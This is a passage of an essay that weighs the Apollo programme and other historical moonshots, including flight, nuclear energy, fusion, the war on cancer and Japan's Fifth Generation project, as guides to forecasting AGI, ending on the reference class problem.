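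In a 2018 dialogue, Eliezer Yudkowsky compared AI developers to engineers who build more and more powerful spaceplanes but have never discovered calculus or the laws of motion. The engineers plan to point a craft at the Moon and fire the engines. It would miss, because the Moon moves and gravity bends the craft's path, and a stronger engine would not fix this. Yudkowsky thinks it takes less understanding to build a very capable AI than to build one that reliably pursues the aims its makers intended, so the capable one may come first.

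One reply is that engineers can learn from failed launches. After a few misses, they could fit a curve to the results and use it as a rough model of orbits for the next launch, without waiting for a complete theory of gravity. NASA fixed the F-1 engine in much this way, and AI companies correct faults in one model before they release the next. But this works only if people are still able to try again after a failure. NASA redesigned its spacecraft after the Apollo 1 fire, whereas Yudkowsky fears that nobody would be left to fix the mistake after losing control of a superintelligence.

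The story of the spaceplanes explains Evans's view but does not show that it is true. People have to study AI systems to find out whether AI developers are missing something as basic as calculus. Evans takes the risk seriously enough to discuss it, but he prefers to think that today's models will turn out to be "just" more software.

### A verdict on the four arguments

Apollo's success despite its doubters shows only that doubters can be wrong. Evans calls it one of the most basic fallacies in predicting technology to assume that because people were wrong about one thing, they must be wrong about another. The doubts were also different in 1961, when well-informed people mostly questioned the cost, date and purpose of a Moon landing, whereas many who doubt AGI question whether anyone has a method that could reach it. Forecasters have recently underestimated AI in mathematics, which is better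 evidence against today's sceptics than anything that happened in the space programme.

Money got results for Apollo because NASA knew what it had to buy. The argument from resources fails for AGI unless we know that too. Scaling laws give the argument more support than it had in McCarthy's day, since companies can now buy a predictable reduction in error. But someone would still have to show how much reduction AGI requires, and Apollo provides no evidence about that.

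The argument from organisation has some value as advice. AI companies could copy NASA's habits of testing parts separately and keeping a backup for anything new, and pooling their computers might save a year or two. They can't copy NASA's method of planning backwards from the landing until they can describe what they are trying to build. Rival companies have also made faster progress than most forecasters expected, which makes it hard to argue that AGI needs an organisation like NASA.

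The argument from missing conditions is the strongest of the four. AGI does lack an agreed definition of completion and a theory that shows how much work remains, and anyone whose confidence came from Apollo should give it up. But those gaps make the date uncertain in both directions, so AGI could also be close. Sceptics who compare the two projects also tend to list only what Apollo had and AI lacks. They leave out an advantage Apollo did not have, which is AI's growing contribution to its own development. This could bring AGI sooner than the missing conditions alone would suggest.

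## What happened to other hard goals that were promised or doubted?

Apollo is a single case, and people cite it because it worked. Flight and nuclear energy also succeeded, much sooner than some experts expected. But governments and scientists have also promised a cure for cancer, fusion power, computers that converse and people on Mars, and those promises turned out very differently.

### Flight

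In the summer of 1901 Wilbur and Orville Wright went home to Ohio disappointed because their new glider had produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated from published tables. According to *Great Aviation Quotes*, Wilbur recalled in Paris in 1908 that he had told his brother that men would not fly for fifty years. The biographer Fred Kelly, whom the blogger O'Malley quotes in *It was encouraging to learn*, gave the figure as a thousand years. Either way, Wilbur was expressing discouragement more than making a considered forecast, and the brothers flew in 1903.

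That autumn the brothers had built a small wind tunnel and tested up to 200 model wings. Each test was quick and cost almost nothing, and the results showed that they could not rely on the published figures. According to Kelly, Orville later found this encouraging because it meant that flight needed more knowledge, not that it was impossible. *They Wouldn't Believe* estimates that the whole effort cost less than $2,000, including an allowance for the brothers' labour. Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had $50,000 from the War Department for a flying machine, which fell into the Potomac River.

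Two days after Langley's first failure, the New York Times estimated in an editorial, quoted in IFLScience's *The New York Times said machines wouldn't fly for a million years*, how long a working flying machine would take. If evolution needed a thousand years to turn a bird with rudimentary wings into a good flier, and ten thousand for a bird with none, then mathematicians and mechanics might need one million to ten million years. The Wrights flew 69 days after the editorial. The Times was right that Langley's machine was a failure, but it judged the whole problem by one man's failure. It also assumed that engineers would make progress more slowly than evolution.

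Wilbur said in Paris that his own mistake had put him off predicting for good. But in January of that year he had written to the engineer Octave Chanute that he still expected anyone else to need at least five years to solve the problem independently (Wright, in *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*). The same month, Henri Farman won a prize in France for flying a circle of more than a kilometre (Business Jet Traveler, *5 Bad Past Predictions about Aviation*). Wilbur could have replied that the French had learned from reports of his gliders, but he had still underestimated his rivals after underestimating himself, despite knowing more about flying than anyone else.

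### Nuclear energy

In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". He was right about the method physicists used at the time, which was to split atoms by firing particles at them. Nearly all the particles missed, so the process used far more energy than it released.

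The physicist Leo Szilard read a newspaper report of the speech and, by his own account, soon thought of another way to release atomic energy. If one neutron could split an atom and release two more neutrons, each of those could split another atom, and the number of neutrons would double at every step. After 80 doublings it would reach about 10²⁴, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. But Szilard did not know which element would behave like this. In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found evidence that uranium splits, and physicists soon confirmed that it releases extra neutrons when it does.

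Early in 1939 Enrico Fermi called a chain reaction in uranium a "remote possibility". When his colleague Isidor Rabi asked what that meant, Fermi said ten per cent. In December 1942 Fermi led the team in Chicago that produced the first one. The Manhattan Project exploded a bomb less than three years later, and in 1954 a Soviet reactor began supplying electricity to a grid.

Fermi's forecast was much better than Rutherford's, since things with a 10% chance sometimes happen. The expected wait for nuclear energy also shortened abruptly. A government that had started a Manhattan Project in 1935 would not have known which element to buy. After one discovery, physicists could work out most of what they needed within a year or two. A forecaster in 1937 could not have predicted this from a trend.

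A later promise in the same field failed. In 1954 the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission, Lewis Strauss, said that Americans' children would enjoy electricity "too cheap to meter". Nuclear power stations work, but customers still pay for each unit of electricity they use.

### The human genome

The Human Genome Project began in 1990. Its American organisers planned to read the roughly three billion chemical letters of human DNA by 2005, for about $3 billion. Frederick Sanger had published a workable method in 1977, and machines that partly automated it had been on sale for several years. The organisers mainly needed to make the method faster and cheaper, and they could measure progress by counting letters and errors.

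In 1998 the company Celera announced that it would sequence the human genome first, and the public project brought its own target date forward to 2003. The public project met that date, two years ahead of its original plan, at a cost of about $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars. Its organisers counted the genome as finished when they had sequenced the parts their methods could read, about 92% of it. The rest was mostly repetitive DNA that they could not piece together. Another group completed it in 2022, 17 years after the original target of 2005.

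The medical benefits came more slowly than the sequence. In June 2000 President Clinton said the work would revolutionise the diagnosis, prevention and treatment of most human diseases. Ten years later Francis Collins, who had led the project, wrote in *Nature* that it had not yet directly affected most people's health care. The organisers had produced the sequence they promised, but it did not explain what most of the DNA did.

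### The war on cancer

In December 1969, five months after the first Moon landing, campaigners ran a newspaper advertisement headed "Mr. Nixon: You can cure cancer." It quoted Sidney Farber, a pioneer of chemotherapy, as saying that a cure was very close and that the country lacked only the will, money and planning that had put a man on the Moon. The campaigners suggested conquering the disease by 1976, the country's 200th birthday. President Nixon made the same comparison in January 1971, when he asked Congress for the kind of effort "that split the atom and took man to the moon". He signed the National Cancer Act that December.

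Farber had some reason for hope. In the 1940s he had produced the first temporary remissions in children with leukaemia, and by the late 1960s doctors were curing some children with the disease using combinations of drugs. But leukaemia cells circulate in the blood, where drugs reach them easily and doctors can count them. Most cancers are solid tumours, and in 1971 nobody knew what made a normal cell become cancerous. The biologist Sol Spiegelman said that an all-out effort at that point would be like trying to reach the Moon "without knowing Newton's laws of gravity".

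About 199 of every 100,000 Americans died of cancer in 1971, after adjusting for age. The rate rose to 215 in 1991 and then fell to about 142 in 2023, which is 29% below the rate when Nixon signed the act. Annual deaths rose from roughly 335,000 to more than 600,000 because the population grew and aged. Doctors can now cure most childhood leukaemia and most testicular cancer, but a large part of the overall fall came from people giving up smoking rather than from new treatments.

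The war on cancer missed its target date completely but later achieved a good deal. A sudden increase in research money can also backfire. *Are Moonshots Giant Leaps of Faith?*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how laboratories hired many young scientists when Congress doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, between 1998 and 2003. The budget then stopped growing, and the share of grant applications that succeeded fell from 30% to 12%, which gave researchers a reason to propose safe projects instead of ambitious ones.

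### Fusion power

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, as the Sun does. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to control it within two decades. In 1958 Sir John Cockcroft said he was 90% certain that a British machine called ZETA had produced fusion, but his laboratory withdrew the claim within months.

Fusion researchers knew more about their goal than AI researchers do about theirs. By 1957 the engineer John Lawson had published the conditions a reactor must meet, which combine the fuel's temperature, its density and how long it keeps its heat. But researchers did not know how to meet those conditions. At the temperatures required, the fuel is a plasma, a gas of charged particles, and it lost heat far faster than early theories had suggested. To test an idea about a bigger plasma, researchers often had to build a bigger machine, which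 took years.

In 1976 American planners published a set of dates for a demonstration power plant, each tied to a level of spending.

| Level of spending | Demonstration plant |
|---|---|
| Maximum effective effort | 1990 |
| Accelerated | 1993 |
| Aggressive | 1998 |
| Moderate | 2005 |
| Roughly constant | Never |

A 1980 law called for a demonstration plant around the end of the century, but Congress did not pay for one, and spending later fell below even the lowest scenario. Fusion researchers often cite these figures to argue that the failure was political rather than scientific. They are right that nobody tested the faster schedules. But seven partners, including the European Union, the United States and China, have supported the international reactor ITER since 2006. They first planned to switch it on in 2016, and their 2024 schedule has research starting in 2034. More money in 1976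 would probably have brought fusion closer, but ITER's delays make it hard to believe that a plant would have been running in 1990.

In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California got 3.15 megajoules of energy from a pellet of fuel after hitting it with 2.05 megajoules of laser light. The lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid. In 2026, 71 years after Bhabha's prediction, no fusion plant sells electricity, though Helion agreed in 2023 to supply Microsoft with fusion electricity from 2028, and other companies have plans for the 2030s.

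### Japan's Fifth Generation

Japan's ten-year Fifth Generation project, which began in 1982, had a goal close to AGI. Its planners wanted computers that could hold a conversation, translate and reason like experts. They believed intelligence consisted largely of drawing logical conclusions from stored knowledge, so they set out to build machines that could make 100 million to a billion such inferences a second. They had a suitable programming language and the example of expert systems, which were starting to sell.

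By 1992 the project had spent more than $400 million, and its best machines had reached roughly the bottom of that range. They could not converse or translate as the planners had hoped. Ordinary computers had become so fast and cheap that few companies wanted the special ones, and the government gave the software away.

The project had a clear test and its engineers more or less passed it, but it measured the wrong thing. Machines learned to converse some thirty years later, by a method that had little to do with logical inference.

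### Mars after Apollo

In September 1969 *The Post-Apollo Space Program*, a report by an official committee called the Space Task Group, concluded that NASA could land people on Mars within 15 years, "by virtue of the Apollo success and other achievements". Thomas Paine, the head of NASA, thought it might happen in the early 1980s. Wernher von Braun, whose team had developed the Saturn V, had proposed a date of 1982 in a plan he presented that August, according to Seradata's *Von Braun's 1982 NASA manned Mars mission plan* (2008).

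The plans to send people to Mars were serious. *Humans to Mars*, a history of Mars planning, describes a Boeing study from January 1968 for a ship almost 200 metres long and weighing 1,000 to 2,000 tonnes, which astronauts would assemble in Earth orbit. Boeing estimated that the programme would cost $29 billion and scheduled the first expedition for 1985. The nuclear rocket engine the ship needed had run for an hour on the ground. But the trips would last 460 to 900 days, and no American had spent more than 14 days in space.

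The committee offered Nixon three options, according to NASA's *55 Years Ago*. One would more than double NASA's budget by 1980 and send people to Mars in the 1980s, another would send them in about 1986, and the third would postpone the Mars trip indefinitely. Nixon chose none of them. He later approved the space shuttle, the only major part of the plan to survive his budget cuts. NASA also had to cancel some of its remaining Moon landings.

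This doesn't show whether NASA could have reached Mars, because it never got to try. The committee had credited Apollo's success to NASA's competence and technology, which it still had in 1969. But the committee also noted that public frustration over Soviet achievements, which had helped win support for Apollo, was "not now present". Apollo had largely settled the rivalry on which the funding had depended, and the workforce of NASA and its contractors had already shrunk from 420,000 to about 190,000.

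Even repeating Apollo has proved difficult. In 2004 President George W. Bush promised a return to the Moon by 2020, and in 2019 the Trump administration set a target of 2024. In April 2026 the four astronauts of Artemis II became the first crew to travel to the Moon since 1972, but they flew around it without landing (OPB, *Artemis II kicks off trip around the moon*, 2026). NASA is targeting summer 2027 for Artemis III, whose crew will practise docking with landers in Earth orbit, and hopes to land astronauts in 2028 (ECOticias, *NASA is targeting summer 2027 for Artemis III*, 2026). It has not chosen which company's lander to use. In an email to staff, NASA's head called the summer 2027 date a "best-case scenario" (Sauers, *Artemis III delays could threaten landing on the moon in 2028*, 2026).

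NASA is attempting more than it did in the 1960s, since it wants a permanent base and one of the two landers depends on refuelling in orbit. It also gets less than 0.5% of federal spending, compared with more than 4% at its peak. Still, nobody has returned to the Moon in the 22 years since 2004, even though engineers in 2004 knew far more than Kennedy's did, including that a landing was possible.

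### The Moon and the ghetto

Shortly before Apollo 11 launched, the civil rights leader Ralph Abernathy brought a group of poor families to see Paine and told him the money would be better spent feeding people. Paine replied that poverty "makes the Apollo program look like child's play", according to Smithsonian Magazine's *While NASA Was Landing on the Moon*.

In his 1977 book *The Moon and the Ghetto*, the economist Richard Nelson asked why a country that could put people on the Moon could not provide safety, health and good schools for many of its citizens. *Can a Moonshot Fix Poverty After All?*, in Issues in Science and Technology, summarises his answer. The people involved in Apollo mostly agreed on what they wanted, had a decent idea of how to achieve it and could easily see what worked. People who want to end poverty disagree about its causes and what would count as success.

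Nelson (2002), in *On the Uneven Evolution of Human Know-How*, explained the mechanism in more detail. He accepted that some problems persist because nobody pays to solve them, such as tropical diseases whose sufferers can't afford drugs, but others persist despite large efforts. In his account, technology advances fastest where a strong applied science lies behind it, because inventors can use the science to identify promising paths and to test ideas cheaply, for example in a wind tunnel or a pilot plant, before they build the real thing.

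Nelson then asked why some fields have strong sciences. He suggested that good experiments come first, and that people build up a useful science when they can change one thing, quickly get a clear result and have others repeat it. To do that, they must describe exactly what they did and keep outside influences from spoiling the result.

His main contrast was between medicine and education. Lime juice prevents scurvy, and sailors could use it long before anyone had heard of vitamins, because almost anyone can follow the instruction "drink lime juice". A teaching method that works in one school often fails in another. Nobody can say exactly which part mattered, the children and teachers differ between schools, and the results may take years to appear. He found business management and economics similar to education, because much of the skill in them is social and hard to put into words.

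This has two implications for anyone planning a moonshot. Nelson thought it "a poor bet" to spend heavily on improving a practice that people barely understand, but he also thought people could sometimes change the task to make it easier to study. Factory owners did this when they broke skilled work into routine steps, which engineers could then mechanise and improve.

### Does his explanation fit?

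Nelson's account can be checked against the other cases by asking what people had when they made the promise or expressed the doubt.

| Goal | Settled theory | Clear test of success | Fast feedback | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight, 1901 | Little | Yes | Yes, with a wind tunnel | Two years later |
| Chain reaction, 1939 | Much of it | Yes | Yes | Under four years later |
| Moon landing, 1961 | Yes | Yes | Yes, for most parts | On time |
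| Human genome, 1990 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Two years early |
| Cure for cancer, 1971 | No | Not for cancer as a whole | No, trials take years | Partial success, decades late |
| Fusion power, 1955 | For the nuclei, not the plasma | Yes | No, machines take years | Not yet |
| Fifth Generation, 1982 | No | For speed, not intelligence | For speed | Speed reached, other goals missed |
| People on Mars, 1969 | Mostly | Yes | No, for long voyages | Cancelled before it began |

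All four successes had a clear test and fast feedback, and none of the others had both for its whole goal. Settled theory mattered less than the comparison with Apollo suggests. The Wrights succeeded with very little of it, and engineers didn't get Ludwig Prandtl's method of calculating the lift of a real wing until 1918. Fusion researchers started with good nuclear physics and a numerical target but are still working towards their goal.

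This pattern is suggestive, but such patterns are easy to find after the event. Someone who already knows that fusion is late and that the F-1 engine worked will tend to call fusion's feedback slow and the engine's fast. The Mars goal failed for lack of money, so it hardly tests Nelson's account.

His own examples of slow progress have also changed. In 2002 he cited breast cancer as a problem that had defied long effort because doctors could not get clear evidence about which treatments worked. But the American death rate from the disease had already begun to fall after 1989, and by 2022 it was about 44% lower. Large trials had slowly given doctors reliable evidence, so the decline is consistent with his explanation of how progress happens, though not with his pessimism.

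In *The Moon and the Ghetto revisited*, Nelson (2011) still saw little progress in teaching children. He added global warming as a prime example of a problem that needed new technology which had been hard to develop. Over roughly the next decade, the cost of electricity from new solar farms fell by about 90%. Solar panels are the sort of product that should improve quickly under his theory, since a factory can test each one in moments, while getting countries to agree on emissions is a social problem. But if his theory can explain both the slow start and the sudden progress, it is little help in predicting when slow progress will speed up.

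The account fits METR's finding that AI models do best on work a computer can check. Nelson's point about factories suggests that AI might also improve at other work, such as a manager's or teacher's, if employers divided the job into smaller pieces with results that are easier to check. The pieces might not add up to the whole job, however, and Nelson doubted that people would want to divide education very far in this way.

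### Which cases should count?

A forecaster who tries to avoid these arguments by counting how often hard goals succeed still has to choose which goals to compare with AGI. That choice can decide how likely a prediction such as AGI by 2036 looks. The logician John Venn described this difficulty, now known as the reference class problem, in the nineteenth century.

| Class of past cases | How they turned out | AGI by 2036 then looks |
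|---|---|---|
| Predictions of AGI that had expired by 2012 | 0 of 15 came true | Very unlikely |
| Large projects with a promised date: Apollo, genome, cancer, fusion, Fifth Generation | 2 of 5 met it | Rather unlikely |
| The same five, plus the Mars plan and the 2020 and 2024 dates for returning to the Moon | 2 of 8 met it | Unlikely |
| AI goals since 2014: Go, Olympiad gold, a Millennium problem, the Riemann hypothesis | 4 of 4 came sooner than most forecasters expected | Likely |
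| Feats that eminent people dismissed: flight, nuclear energy | 2 of 2 happened | Almost certain |

Each of these classes sounds reasonable, but one more decision about what to include could change any of them. Adding driverless taxis and the replacement of radiologists to the AI goals would make that tally four out of six. In 1775 the French Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer consider designs for perpetual-motion machines. If those designs count as feats that eminent people dismissed, the figure in the bottom row falls from near certainty to almost zero.

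The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised estimating probabilities from the narrowest class of cases for which reliable statistics exist. This works for car insurance because insurers have records of thousands of drivers of the same age in the same town. The narrowest class for AGI contains only AGI, which has not happened, so it provides no statistics. Even the class of moonshots may be too broad to be informative. *Are Moonshots Giant Leaps of Faith?* argues that they are "unique historical events rather than a class of phenomena", and that analysts learn more by studying each one separately.

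The list of cases is also biased, because people remember successes better than failures (survivorship bias). Hardly anyone says that AGI will be like the nuclear-powered aircraft or Project Mohole, two projects that failed. Kennedy cancelled the aircraft in March 1961, two months before he proposed the Moon landing, because 15 years of work and about $1 billion had not produced one. Congress stopped funding Mohole, an attempt to drill through the Earth's crust to the mantle, in 1966.

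Suppose governments announce a hundred hard goals and reach twenty. If people still talk about fifteen of the successes but only five of the failures, three-quarters of the remembered cases will be successes, although the true rate was one in five. The bias can also run the other way, because critics of technology collect notorious failures, and projects that meet a modest goal on time rarely appear on anyone's list.

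Success can change how people remember the doubts. In 1969 Physics Today's *Reflections on the Moon* suggested that a reasonable bookmaker would have offered a thousand to one against a landing when Kennedy announced the goal. NASA's leaders had thought at the time that the chances were good. When people remember the odds as longer than they seemed at the time, the success seems to be stronger proof that doubters of other projects are wrong.

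Even without these biases, there are too few cases for a useful base rate. If the five projects with promised dates were a random sample, two successes would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 5% to 85% (a 95% confidence interval). But each project is on the list because it became famous, so the real uncertainty is wider still.
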